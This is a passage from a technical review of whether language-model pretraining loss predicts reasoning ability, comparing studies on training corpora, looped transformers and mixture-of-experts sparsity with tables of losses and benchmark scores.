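The first version of *LLMs on the Line* reported a moderate effect of the tokenizer, but the published version reports a minor one, and its abstract lists the tokenizer among the factors with limited impact. One set of public models deviated from the curve, possibly because they used the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them, while the researchers' own models used separate tables.

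The finding is consistent with the weak link that Schaeffer and Koyejo found between bits per byte and GSM8K scores across 85 tokenizers, because the two comparisons cover very different ranges of loss. A curve can stay in nearly the same place over a wide range of loss even when small differences in loss between finished models do little to predict which one scores higher.

The optimiser result is narrower than its label suggests because it in effect compares different settings of one optimiser, AdamW. The researchers varied the learning rate, the weight decay (a pull that keeps parameters small) and the schedule for reducing the learning rate. They also tried Adam, an older relative of AdamW, but most of those runs failed to converge and they left them out.

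### Three corpora compared

The paper also reports individual models, which show how large the effect of the data can be. Three Llama models with 417 million parameters each trained on about 8 billion tokens, and differed only in the corpus. Their losses in nats per token were:

| Trained on | RefinedWeb | SlimPajama | Average of five validation texts | Average answer loss on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
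| FineWeb-Edu | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 3.77 | 3.49 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, but their answer losses differ by 0.74 nats. The model trained on The Pile has the lowest validation loss but does much worse on the answers than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, so the reversal in the invented example also occurs in practice.

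The apparent size of the reversal depends on the validation text, as it did for CoQA. The average includes held-out text from each model's own training corpus, which favours the model trained on The Pile because that corpus has the most distinctive text. None of the three models was trained on RefinedWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, and their losses on it rank them in the same order as their answer losses. But the gaps are only 0.03 and 0.05 nats, far too small to suggest the large difference in answer loss. On SlimPajama, a cleaned mixture of web text and other sources, the model with the lowest answer loss has the highest validation loss.

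MMLU accounts for most of the difference in answers:

| Trained on | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.24 | 5.73 | 5.26 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| The Pile | 4.46 | 5.96 | 5.55 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| C4 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 5.63 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

MMLU accounts for about five-sixths of the difference in average score between FineWeb-Edu and C4. C4 is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests of everyday common sense. Educational pages plausibly help with exam questions, but this may be partly because models learn from them to answer by letter. The table therefore doesn't prove that training on FineWeb-Edu made the model better at reasoning.

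Swapping Llama for a Mamba model of the same size changed answer loss much less than changing the training data did. When the two models were trained on The Pile or C4, their average answer losses differed by at most 0.03 nats. When they were trained on FineWeb-Edu, both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that corpus, but Mamba's average answer loss was 0.16 lower. In a slightly smaller pair, Mamba's was 0.18 lower.

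### What the comparison leaves out

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used nine multiple-choice benchmarks. Most test common sense, and the hardest are MMLU and ARC-Challenge. None requires a long calculation, so the study doesn't show that models with equal loss on the same data are equally good at problems like those in GSM8K.

The models they trained themselves were also small, with at most 420 million parameters and about 8.4 billion training tokens. The larger public models followed clear trends, but some had too few saved copies to fit a curve.

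The study measures answer loss instead of accuracy, so it can compare models too weak to score above chance. The law describes such models well. For example, Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, but its answer loss fell along a smooth curve. Two models with equal answer loss may still differ in accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities they assign to the wrong options.

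Some architectures change the result, including transformers that run the same layers repeatedly and those that send each token through only part of the network. The researchers argued that other architectures would hardly change it because Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the dominant designs so well.

### When a corpus doesn't teach a model to use examples

The effect of data also shows up in actual scores. For *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, researchers at the Korean company Naver trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on different parts of a Korean corpus. The models shared a vocabulary, and the researchers measured perplexity on the same 70,000 texts from all seven sources. One of the tests was KorQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage after seeing four solved examples:

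| Training text | Size of corpus, billion tokens | Perplexity | KorQuAD, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 150 | 152 | 50.7% |
| Online community posts | 82.5 | 171 | 3.1% |
| Question-and-answer site | 27.0 | 188 | 4.9% |
| Reader comments | 40.7 | 225 | 14.7% |
| Five public datasets | 5.9 | 226 | 30.2% |
| News | 73.1 | 235 | 0.1% |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 549 | 0.7% |

The model with the best perplexity scores high and the one with the worst scores low, but perplexity ranks the models in between badly. The model trained on community posts has the second-lowest perplexity and almost never answers correctly. The one trained on five small public datasets, which include news, written language and transcribed speech, is much worse at predicting the validation text but gets nearly a third of the answers right.

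Mixing sources could produce an ability that neither source produced alone. A model trained on the question-and-answer site and the encyclopedias together scored 42.1%. Its perplexity was 165, and its loss was only 0.04 nats per token lower than that of the model trained on community posts. Mixing did not always help. A model trained on community posts and news together had a better perplexity, 154, but scored just 9.0%.

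The weak models had learned more than these scores suggest. On a test of sorting news headlines by topic, the model trained on community posts scored 38 out of 100 with no examples in the prompt and 11 with 70 examples. The model trained on news fell from 48 to 14. Examples made both models worse, so they mainly lacked the ability to learn from a prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the tasks, the scores differed much less between corpora.

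The Korean tasks cover reading, translation and classification, so they don't test multi-step reasoning. But a model that can't use the worked examples in a GSM8K prompt would do badly on that benchmark even if it had learned the necessary arithmetic.

### Choosing between 25 corpora

Developers choosing training data need a signal that works across corpora. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested several such signals by training 1,050 models, using three random seeds for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The corpora included well-known collections and variants with different filters or mixtures, or with parts such as code removed.

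DataDecide compares 25 training corpora by the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Each small model took roughly a fortieth of the computation of a large one.

None of the eight methods tested for fitting and extrapolating a scaling law did better than ranking the corpora at one model size with the same computation. An extrapolated law can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't, but errors in the fits seem to have cancelled this advantage.

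For small models, the average probability of the correct answer, which is essentially answer loss on another scale, was usually at least as good a signal as accuracy. The total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, also worked well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a high total indicates the training text covered the subject of the questions. A small model may give the listed answers high probability before it can tell the right one from the wrong ones. Signals that penalise probability on wrong answers became better only when the models used at least a tenth of the target model's computation.

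Using small models' probabilities, the researchers could predict which corpus was better for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks more than 80% of the time, with 0.01% of the compute needed for the target model. Using probabilities instead of accuracy was decisive for programming, because the small models solved almost none of the problems, so ranking corpora by accuracy was little better than ranking them at random.

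The same change did not help on two maths benchmarks, one of which was GSM8K. Results from small models could be used to predict which of two corpora would give correct solutions a higher probability at 1 billion parameters, and these predictions were right for more than 80% of pairs. They could not be used to predict which corpus would give higher accuracy, probably because 1-billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that differences in their scores are mostly noise. If so, the experiment does not show whether the probability of a correct solution would identify the best corpus for a larger model that can do the maths.

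All these signals come from benchmark answers. Magnusson and colleagues did not compare them with web loss, so their 80% figure is not evidence that web loss can be used to choose between corpora.

### How much code to include

Web loss and reasoning may conflict when code is added to the training data. A developer who replaces part of the web text with code should expect a somewhat higher web loss, because the model trains on less of the kind of text used to measure that loss. If the model nevertheless reasons better, choosing the mixture with the lower web loss gives a model that reasons worse.

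*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists earlier studies in which adding code to pretraining or fine-tuning improved reasoning across tasks and model sizes. Its summary doesn't include the models' losses on web text, so it doesn't show how often better reasoning comes with a higher web loss, or how large the increase is.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the architecture and training data make-up of 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, then trained a statistical model to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding this information to parameter and token counts improved predictions on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. They estimated that a training mixture with 15% to 25% code balances performance on language tasks and code tasks.

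Many developers don't publish the make-up of their training data, so Liu and colleagues estimated it by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorting them by type. Where the real proportions were known, the share of web-like text in a model's output correlated at 0.92 with the share in its training data.

The 15% to 25% range is a pattern among existing models, not an experimental result. Developers who include more code may also filter their data better or train in other ways that help. The study also predicts scores directly from the recipe without using loss, so it can't show whether models with more code reason better than their web loss would predict.

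### Equal loss as a working assumption

Lourie and colleagues base their small experiments on the premise that equal loss means equal ability when the data stay fixed. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues in support. If it holds, a researcher can compare two designs by measuring which one reaches a given loss with less computation.

They tried this on the old question of whether a transformer's normalisation layers should go before or after each main block of computation. These layers keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. They trained models of both kinds with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using at least 128 combinations of settings at each size. Placing the layers before the blocks made the models easier to tune and gave better results over the sizes tested, which matches the choice the field had reached after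 nearly three years.

They recommend checking the assumption each time, since testing finished models on a few benchmarks takes far less compute than training them. In their own check, they plotted accuracy on several easy tasks, including ARC-Easy, against pretraining loss, and both designs followed the same trend. The check works only for tasks on which very small models already make progress, so it can't be used for multi-step maths.

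Lourie and colleagues go further, writing that loss "fully captures capability" as long as the data are held fixed. The experiments behind this statement mostly measured answer loss on common-sense questions, across a few model designs trained with nearly the same optimiser, so they don't establish the claim for reasoning.

Because the correspondence fails when the data change, Lourie and colleagues expect small experiments to be of limited use for choosing data until researchers find another approach. The rankings in DataDecide suggest that signals from benchmark answers can already help researchers choose data, at least for multiple-choice tests and programming.

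## Looped transformers: higher loss, better reasoning

Lourie and colleagues assumed that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, and this held for the ordinary designs they compared. Looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times, are a harder test. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues at Google (2024) trained looped models that predicted text worse than an ordinary transformer but did better on some reasoning tasks. Later experiments support part of this result, but the part about maths remains uncertain.

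### Two fair comparisons

An ordinary transformer with 24 layers has a separate set of parameters for each layer. A looped transformer might have 12 layers and run them twice, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. It then does 24 layers of computation with about half the parameters.

A 12-layer model looped twice can be compared with an ordinary 12-layer model, which has the same number of parameters but does half the computation, or with an ordinary 24-layer model, which does the same computation but has twice the parameters. At equal parameters, looping usually improves both loss and benchmark scores, as in the small models of *LoopMTP* (2026). The conflict between loss and reasoning appears mainly at equal computation.

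Saunshi and colleagues trained all their models on 250 billion tokens of The Pile. The baseline had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters, and each looped model repeated a smaller stack of layers to reach 24 layers of computation. They tested the models on 19 tasks in four groups: closed-book questions, which require recalling facts; open-book questions, which come with a passage containing the answer; maths word problems; and "reasoning primitives", which are small puzzles about variables, such as finding d given a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b.

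| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, one pass | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, one pass | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, two passes | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, one pass | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six passes | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

A model with 12 layers looped twice had a loss 0.065 nats higher than the baseline's, but scored 5 points higher on maths and almost 4 points higher on the primitives. A model with four layers looped six times had only a sixth of the baseline's layers and scored highest on the primitives, but it did far worse on factual knowledge.

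Looping closed 48% of the gap between the 4-layer and 24-layer models in perplexity, 52% in closed-book questions, 61% in open-book questions and 77% in maths. On the primitives it closed 133%, so the looped model overtook the baseline. Every looped model beat the baseline on the primitives, but only the 12-layer one was clearly ahead on maths. The more general finding is that looped models do better at maths than their loss would suggest, though not always better than the baseline.

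### Scores at equal perplexity

To compare models at the same loss, Saunshi and colleagues tested each model every 20,000 training steps. They plotted its scores against log perplexity (the loss) and fitted a straight line for each model. On closed-book questions, the lines for 12 layers looped twice and 12 layers used once coincided. On open-book questions and maths, the looped model's line was higher. The difference was largest on the primitives, where the looped model did well through most of the period plotted.

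The two models' losses overlapped only partly, so some of this comparison relies on extending the lines. Some of the finished models happen to have nearly equal perplexity, and they give the same picture without any extrapolation:

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, one pass | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 8 layers, three passes | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
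| 8 layers, one pass | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| 4 layers, six passes | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Within each pair, recall scores differ by less than half a point, while scores on the primitives differ by about 20 points or more. Perplexity is thus a good predictor of how many facts these models know, looped or not, but a poor predictor of how well they follow a chain of variables.

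### Making layers similar without looping

If reusing layers helps reasoning, making layers merely similar might help too. Saunshi and colleagues trained the 24-layer baseline again with an extra term in the training objective that pushed the weights of each block of four layers towards those of the next block. By the end of training, the cosine similarity between successive blocks was about 0.98 or higher, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction.

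This model's perplexity was 7.38, almost the same as the baseline's 7.40, but it scored 36.4 on maths and 57.2 on the primitives, compared with the baseline's 29.3 and 47.5. The two models had the same size, architecture and data, so this is a more direct counterexample to the premise than looping is. However, this model was the best of five settings. The other four scored between 31.0 and 32.8 on maths, still above the baseline, but the one with a weaker push scored only 42.5 on the primitives, below the baseline.

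Earlier work had produced similar layers by copying them during training. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIDAS, a method that starts training with a shallow network. At each stage, MIDAS copies the middle block of layers and inserts the copy next to the original, until the network reaches full depth. The layers can then change independently, but their weights remain similar.

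The ordinary and MIDAS models trained on the same 500 billion tokens in the same order. Training with MIDAS was about 25% faster because much of it used a shallower network.

| Model size | Loss, ordinary | Loss, MIDAS | Closed-book, ordinary | Closed-book, MIDAS | Maths, ordinary | Maths, MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.996 | 2.009 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| 2 billion | 1.926 | 1.929 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 27.1 | 38.2 |
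| 8 billion | 1.841 | 1.844 | 21.1 | 21.8 | 34.9 | 43.1 |

The maths gains appeared at all three model sizes, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Growing the network in stages does not produce them by itself. With the same schedule, an older method that copies the last layers instead of the middle ones scored 17.3 on maths at 1 billion parameters, well below ordinary training.

The maths scores in the table come from easy word problems, with a calculator used for the arithmetic. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt and no calculator, both 2-billion-parameter models scored 3.0%, and at 8 billion MIDAS led by only 5.5% to 4.5%. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, MIDAS led by more, scoring 10.4% against 5.3% at 2 billion parameters and 15.2% against 12.3% at 8 billion.

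### Depth and storage

Saunshi and colleagues explain the pattern by what each kind of task needs. Storing many facts takes many parameters, and passing through the same parameters again adds no storage. A problem with several dependent steps needs depth, because the computations have to happen one after another, but the steps may all use the same rule.

Addition illustrates this. The researchers trained small transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers and give the total without writing any intermediate steps:

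| Model | Layers of computation | Accuracy on 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, one pass | 12 | 100.0% |
| 1 layer, twelve passes | 12 | 99.6% |
| 2 layers, one pass | 2 | 38.8% |
| 1 layer, one pass | 1 | 0.0% |

A second task, p-hop induction, helps show how one layer can do so much. The model reads a string of letters, finds the previous occurrence of the last letter, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats this p times. Suppose the model first stores, at each position, where one hop leads. If position 20 leads to 13, and 13 leads to 8, the model can look up what is stored at 13 to find that two hops from 20 lead to 8. Repeating the look-up gives the destination after four hops, then eight, sixteen and thirty-two.

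Because the rule is the same each time, one layer can apply it repeatedly. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer needs only ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 passes for p hops, or seven for 32 hops. In their experiment, one layer reached 99.5% accuracy on 32 hops with six passes and 49.0% with one.

This account may also explain why loss usually predicts reasoning well. In ordinary transformers, depth and storage capacity tend to grow together, so a larger model has a lower loss and can perform more sequential steps. Looping adds depth but not storage capacity. If predicting web text depends more on stored knowledge than on long chains of steps, a looped model will reason better than its loss would suggest.

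But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the toy experiments show only that training can find them when the data contain only the task. Neither shows that a model trained on web text learns such reusable rules. Saunshi and colleagues call the cause of the effect an open question.

Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) offer a competing explanation in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*. They suggest that looping changes the shape of the loss surface, so that training keeps making progress on hard patterns after the model has learned the easy ones. In their toy experiment, a single attention layer stopped improving on hard sequences early, while the same layer with three passes improved from 44.65% to 54.72% late in training. But the looped model did three times as much computation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the loss surface's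 shape from the benefit of extra depth.

### How firm the maths result is

The maths scores in the looping study are noisy. The ordinary six-layer model scored slightly higher than the ordinary eight-layer model (17.7 against 17.1), although its perplexity was much worse.

Saunshi and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the first four and last four layers separate and looped only the middle four, four times. It had the same number of layers and used the same computation as 12 layers looped twice. It had better perplexity (7.81 against 7.90) and did better on recall and the primitives, but it scored lower on maths (28.3 against 34.3). Either the exact form of looping matters a great deal for maths, or differences of several points are partly chance. In both cases, the 5-point lead over the baseline is weak evidence that looping in general improves maths.

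Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested similar tasks more carefully at equal computation. They trained 116 models on educational web pages, with the middle layers making one, two, four or eight passes, and fitted

L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^α + B/D^β

This is the usual scaling law with a new measure of size, where N₁ is the number of parameters outside the loop, N₂ the number inside it and r the number of passes. The exponent φ measures how much the extra passes help, from 0 if they don't help at all to 1 if using a block four times is as good as having four separate blocks. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes were equivalent to 4^0.46, or 1.9, separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes had about the same loss as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with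 1 billion.

Loss was therefore higher for the looped models at every computing budget. To see which abilities suffered, Schwethelm and colleagues measured answer loss on four groups of tasks, many of them the same as in the Google study. Their largest pair of models, trained on 47 billion tokens, gave these results:

| Loss on | Ordinary | Four passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out web text | 2.047 | 2.108 | +0.061 |
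| Factual questions | 2.123 | 2.204 | +0.081 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.980 | 1.030 | +0.050 |
| Maths word problems | 1.494 | 1.522 | +0.028 |
| Reasoning primitives | 0.802 | 0.797 | −0.005 |

The storage explanation predicts this order, with the largest penalty on facts and none on the primitives. But looping didn't clearly improve the model's reasoning. The researchers trained smaller models three times each, and the differences in maths and primitives were no larger than the variation between seeds.

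The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. Schwethelm and colleagues looped only the middle layers, and the Google study's middle-looped model also failed to beat its baseline on maths. The Google model did beat its baseline by 9 points on the primitives, a gain that Schwethelm and colleagues did not reproduce. However, the Google models trained on about five times as much text, and the Google study measured accuracy instead of answer loss. Either difference could have affected the results.

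### Larger looped models

Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, report both loss and GSM8K scores for looped models and ordinary ones trained on the same data. Their first group trained on 310 billion tokens, of which the last 100 billion were questions and instructions with answers. The second group was larger and trained on 419 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data. Loss here is in bits per byte on Wikipedia text, and the looped models used three passes through 24 layers:

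| Model | Loss | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *After training on questions and answers* | | | | |
| 24 layers, one pass | 0.796 | 57.3 | 46.5 | 69.1 |
| 24 layers, three passes | 0.809 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 81.6 |
| 72 layers, one pass | 0.736 | 67.9 | 58.2 | 82.8 |
| *After ordinary pretraining only* | | | | |
| 24 layers, one pass | 0.744 | 61.4 | 37.3 | 17.0 |
| 24 layers, three passes | 0.725 | 66.7 | 46.6 | 33.8 |
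| 72 layers, one pass | 0.683 | 72.0 | 53.5 | 44.8 |

In the first group, the looped model has the highest loss of the three but nearly matches the 72-layer model on GSM8K, with 37% as many parameters. In the second group, ranking the three models by loss gives the correct order on every benchmark in the table.

The question-and-answer stage may have caused the reversal. It moved the models away from ordinary text, and its data included GSM8K's training problems. Marchenko and colleagues did not report the first group's loss from before that stage, so it is unclear whether the order was different then. Each model also comes from a single training run.

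Even in the second group, looping improved GSM8K scores more than it improved loss. The looped model closed 31% of the loss gap between the two ordinary models and 60% of the GSM8K gap. But it also closed 58% of the gap on MMLU and 50% on HellaSwag, so the larger gains were not specific to reasoning.

Loss can also stay flat while a model's reasoning score improves. In the same runs, Marchenko and colleagues continued training the ordinary 24-layer model to 839 billion tokens. Its loss on Wikipedia text stayed at 0.744, while its GSM8K score rose from 17.0 to 25.4. They had changed the data mixture and raised the learning rate again for this stage, and a high learning rate can temporarily keep the loss from showing a model's progress.

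If looped models have a higher loss because they have fewer parameters, restoring the parameters should remove the difference. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, restored them using networks that send each token through only a few of many parallel parts, so adding parts doesn't add computation. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice and had narrower layers to offset the second pass's extra computation. They closely matched the ordinary models in computation per token, total parameters and memory use.

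The looped models had a lower loss at every size, up to 54 billion parameters, and needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation to reach a given loss. Their benchmark scores were also better, by more than expected from the difference in loss.

### Whether architecture matters

These results may not conflict with the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues that architecture barely affects the relation between web loss and answer loss. The architectures they trained, Llama and Mamba, differ in how a layer combines information, but both use each layer once. Looping changes how much computation a model does for each parameter it stores.

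The studies also used different tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used no maths word problems or variable puzzles. In the Google study, looped and ordinary models also fell on the same line when the task was recall. In the first group trained by Marchenko and colleagues, the looped model scored close to the ordinary model of its own size on HellaSwag, as its loss would suggest, but not on GSM8K. MMLU fits this division less neatly, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues included it in their tests, yet the looped model came close to the 72-layer model on it.

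The choice of measure may also contribute, because exact-match scoring can magnify small gains in answer loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared answer losses, and the looping study that also compared answer losses found smaller effects than the one that compared accuracy.

Both findings can therefore be true. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite MIDAS as a training method that changes how perplexity translates into accuracy, and leave open whether other unconventional designs do the same. A developer comparing designs that use each layer once can reasonably rank them by loss, at least for tests of common sense. To compare a design that reuses layers with one that doesn't, the developer needs to test reasoning directly.

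## Mixture-of-experts models: loss falls while maths scores worsen

A mixture-of-experts model can store more parameters without doing more computation on each token, the reverse of looping, which adds computation but no parameters. If a low loss depends heavily on stored facts while maths problems depend more on computation, enlarging a model this way should help recall more than reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that beyond a certain point, the extra parameters still lowered the loss but made their models worse at school maths.

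### Experts, routing and sparsity

In each layer of a transformer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network processes the result. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token.

The router gives every expert a score s for the token and keeps the k experts with the highest scores, which is known as top-k routing. It then turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

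weight of expert i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the k chosen experts)

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two process the token, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do nothing. An extra term in the training objective spreads tokens across the experts so that they don't all go to a few.

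A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts. Total parameters include every expert, while active parameters are only those the model uses to process a single token, so they determine the computation per token. Nakamura and colleagues define sparsity as the share of experts that stay idle, 1 − k/E, where E is the number of experts in a layer and k is the number active for each token.

Adding experts while k stays fixed raises the total but leaves the active parameters almost unchanged. For one of the widths in their study (1,024, the length of a token's internal vector) and k = 2, the published dimensions imply the following sizes, counting only the experts:

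| Experts per layer | Sparsity | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.750 | 0.8 billion | 0.2 billion | 155 |
| 16 | 0.875 | 1.6 billion | 0.2 billion | 78 |
| 32 | 0.938 | 3.2 billion | 0.2 billion | 39 |
| 64 | 0.969 | 6.4 billion | 0.2 billion | 19 |
| 128 | 0.984 | 12.9 billion | 0.2 billion | 10 |
| 256 | 0.992 | 25.8 billion | 0.2 billion | 5 |

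### Where loss and maths part ways

All the main models had 16 layers and followed the design of Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model. The researchers used three widths (512, 1,024 and 2,048), 8 to 256 experts per layer and k from 2 to 16, though they tried fewer combinations at the largest width. They trained every model with AdamW on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific and reference text, and about 1 billion related to code.

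With width and k fixed, models with more experts always had a lower training loss, and their loss on held-out text from the same mixture was lower too. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise reports that sparser models can reach a lower training loss at each of five compute budgets.

As training loss fell, answer loss on TriviaQA and HellaSwag also fell, and accuracy rose. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, answer loss fell at first and then rose while training loss kept falling. GSM8K accuracy also stopped improving, and in some cases it dropped.

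Exact-match scoring can't have produced this reversal, because answer loss also started to rise. Answer loss depends on how the reference solution is worded, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since accuracy dropped too in some cases.

Du and colleagues had found that dense models of different sizes followed a single curve when their scores were plotted against loss. Nakamura and colleagues drew a similar plot for mixture-of-experts models, including copies saved during training. Error rates on TriviaQA and HellaSwag depended on the training loss and hardly at all on sparsity. But on the maths benchmarks, models with the same loss and different sparsity had clearly different error rates.

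Models with more active parameters reached a lower training loss before their answer loss on the maths problems began to rise, and their best answer loss was lower. Among models with the same number of active parameters, sparser ones did better on every benchmark when that number was small. When it was large, denser models did better on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, but sparser ones still did better on TriviaQA and HellaSwag.

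The training mixture contained GSM8K's training problems and several synthetic sets derived from them, so the sparser models might have memorised this material. To check, the researchers replaced most of it with other maths text and trained again. Scores on GSM8K were lower but varied with sparsity in the same way. Models with 32 layers also showed the pattern, although depth can itself change reasoning.

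### Active computation and tokens per parameter

Nakamura and colleagues propose two causes. One is the amount of computation a model does on each token. At the same training loss, models that used more experts per token (a larger k) did better on the maths problems. But k had a negligible effect when active parameters stayed constant, so the total computation per token seems to matter rather than the number of experts that share it.

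The model has to be trained with the extra computation. The researchers took a model with 128 experts that had been trained with k = 2 and raised k only at test time. Doubling k sometimes made single attempts more accurate, but with majority voting over many attempts, k = 2 did best.

This comparison gives models with a larger k one advantage, because each extra active expert increases the compute used in training. It shows that loss doesn't fully describe these models, but it doesn't show that a larger k is the best use of a fixed compute budget.

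The other proposed cause is the amount of training data per parameter. All six models in the table above are trained on 125 billion tokens, but with k = 2 each expert processes on average 31 billion of them when there are 8 experts and only 1 billion when there are 256. Recall kept improving as the number of tokens per total parameter fell, but maths accuracy peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter. The suggested reason is that facts mainly need storage, while a reasoning skill needs many training examples per parameter. At the same number of tokens per parameter, a larger k still gave better maths scores, which is the best evidence that the two causes are distinct.

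The figure of 20 is approximate because the number of experts doubles from one model to the next, so the possible ratios lie near 10, 20 and 40, with little in between. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing computation between size and data in dense models also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, but the agreement may be a coincidence.

A shortage of data may also explain much of the reversal between sparse and dense models, in which denser models do better among those with many active parameters. At a width of 512, even a model with 256 experts has only 6.4 billion parameters, which leaves 19 tokens per parameter, so none of those models goes far past the suggested peak. At a width of 2,048, a model reaches that size with just 16 experts. Wider models, which have more active parameters, therefore run short of data with fewer experts.

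### Code and repeated data

The researchers repeated the experiment with programming, training models on 95 billion tokens of educational Python code and 30 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. As before, answer loss eventually rose while training loss kept falling. Among models with many active parameters, the denser ones solved more problems on the first attempt.

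This extends the pattern beyond arithmetic, but the code experiment has a complication that the maths experiment lacked, because the researchers repeated the code four times to get 95 billion tokens. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters and varied how often the data repeated. At 80 million active parameters, dense models could make about eight passes through the data with little harm, while sparse ones began to get worse at four. Sparse models with more total parameters deteriorated faster, and by 32 passes the dense models were better.

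Jha and colleagues saw the same deterioration in loss on held-out code when they mixed repeated code with fresh web text, a mixture similar to Nakamura and colleagues'. Some of the decline on HumanEval and MBPP may therefore come from repetition. The original maths mixture used about half or less of each source, so repeated passes over the same text can't explain the decline on GSM8K.

### Reinforcement learning and majority voting

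A base model may have abilities that a single attempt doesn't show. Nakamura and colleagues therefore had each model write 128 solutions to every GSM8K problem and took the most frequent answer. In a separate experiment, they trained the models further on GSM8K's training problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, a model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem.

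Both procedures raised scores, but accuracy still rose and then fell as training loss decreased. GRPO on a different set of maths problems gave the same result. The pattern also held at every sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's attempts vary.

As the number of sampled solutions grew, the decline became milder in models with k = 8 but more pronounced in those with k = 2. For models trained without GSM8K-related data, the relation between sparsity and accuracy changed somewhat after GRPO, and Nakamura and colleagues left this change for later work. Their finding that reinforcement learning preserves the pattern is therefore best supported for models pretrained on similar problems.

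### Why more experts may not help with graph problems

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, had earlier given a theoretical reason why experts might help with recall more than with reasoning. They considered a network of points joined by lines, with a fixed start and destination, and asked whether a third point is joined directly to both. A person could solve this by listing the neighbours of the start and of the destination, then looking for a point on both lists.

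They studied a transformer with one layer. Its attention step has to squeeze what it has gathered about both lists into a vector of limited length before any expert can work on it. If the vector is too short, it can't hold enough information to settle whether the lists overlap, and no expert can recover what is missing. In symbols, a model that always succeeds must satisfy

m · H ≥ c · V / log N

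where m is the width, H the number of attention heads, V the number of points, N the length of the input and c some constant. The number of experts doesn't appear in the formula.

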